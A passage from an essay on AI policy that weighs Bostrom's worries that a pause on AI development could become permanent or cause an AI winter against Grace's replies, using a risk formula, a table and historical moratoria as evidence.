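Bostrom also fears that if people ignore calls for a pause and no catastrophe follows, they will stop listening to warnings. After the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, no leading developer stopped and no catastrophe followed. Yet three years later, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for the means to slow down, and OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training. This counts against Bostrom's fear, though one case does not prove much. He accepts that even a failed campaign can do some good, for instance by bringing more money to safety research.

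Some of these dangers are less likely to occur together. A loosely enforced pause is likely to push work into secret projects and uncooperative countries, while a strictly enforced one is more likely to lead to repression or become permanent. Adding up all 14 dangers as if they would happen together therefore makes pausing look worse than it is. But a government that guards against one danger may make another more likely.

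### Whether a pause would ever end

The last item on Bostrom's list is a short pause that turns into a permanent ban, or that leaders keep extending without making it permanent. He suggests two ways this could happen. Leaders might procrastinate each time the launch date arrives, like a swimmer who has decided to go in but keeps putting it off at the edge of cold water. Or the people in charge may always be fairly young and healthy, with good personal reasons to wait, because others replace them by the time they are old.

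The second explanation is weaker than it looks, at least in Bostrom's basic model. If the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, someone with 60 years left to live should want to wait almost 13 years, until the risk is about 13%. New leaders with 60 years left would want to launch at the same level of risk, so replacing the old ones would not postpone the launch. A permanent delay would need some other cause, such as procrastination or leaders who refuse any launch with a noticeable risk.

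Grace finds it strange to fear that a delay would never end. She compares this to being on fire and not wanting the flames put out in case you can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people will remember it and come back to it. She also asks why today's society should trust itself so much more than its successors that it would run a huge risk to keep them from making the decision.

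Her reply is convincing about forgetting, but people can remember a technology and still refuse to use it. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, a year after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country closed its last reactors in 1990. They voted against it again in 2011, after Fukushima. Neighbouring France has produced most of its electricity from nuclear power throughout, so Italians could see that it worked. Whether they were wrong is a matter of opinion, and Grace could say that each generation was entitled to decide. But a ban on AI could also last for decades while everyone knew what they were giving up.

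A loss of funding might also make a pause last longer than intended. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that investment drives much of the present progress and that investors are easily frightened. On this view, a pause would probably lead to an "AI winter", a period when funding is scarce, and progress would then depend on the slow improvement of ordinary computer chips. AI went through such winters in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s, and funding returned both times. A winter could therefore add ten years or more to a short pause, but it would probably not be permanent.

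The more someone expects a pause to cause an AI winter, the less they should worry about overhang. If investors leave, companies build fewer data centres and pay fewer researchers, so less computing power and research build up during the pause. If investment continues, the overhang is larger, but development can restart easily.

How much the risk of a permanent ban matters depends on how much safety the pause brings and how bad a permanent ban would be. If never building superintelligence would be as bad as extinction, and other dangers are left aside, a pause is worthwhile as long as

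chance that it becomes permanent < (launch risk now − launch risk after the pause) / (1 − launch risk after the pause)

| What the pause does to the launch risk | Highest acceptable chance of permanence if a permanent ban is as bad as extinction | If it is half as bad |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts it from 10% to 5% | 5% | 11% |
| Cuts it from 20% to 5% | 16% | 33% |
| Cuts it from 50% to 5% | 47% | 100% |

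The chance that a pause becomes permanent is hardly a reason to avoid it for someone who thinks humanity could do very well without superintelligence. But if someone thinks a permanent ban would be nearly as bad as extinction, even a 10% chance of one is enough to rule out a pause that only lowers the launch risk from 10% to 5%.

Bostrom thinks the risk that a pause becomes permanent depends on the kind of pause. If a leading company pauses on its own, the pause ends once a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, especially if it comes from a popular movement against AI rather than from officials dealing with a practical problem. A worldwide ban is the most likely to become permanent, because people could not see the benefits of continued development in another country.

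The terms of a pause also affect how long it lasts. If it expires on a fixed date, its supporters have to win a new decision to extend it. If it lasts until officials finish a task, as with the American suspension of virus research in 2025, it runs longer whenever they are late, even if nobody decides to extend it. Under Irving's proposal, a company that paused alone would resume training if the others did not pause too.

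The biologists' 60-day pause lasted a year, and the three-month ban in Cambridge lasted about seven months, but both ended, as did the pauses of 1974 and 2014. This is only mild evidence for Grace, because those pauses covered a few kinds of experiment and never turned the public against biology as a whole. A popular pause on AI would provide better evidence once its stated conditions had been met. Grace would look right if leaders then lifted the pause, but Bostrom's fear would look much more serious if they invented new conditions.
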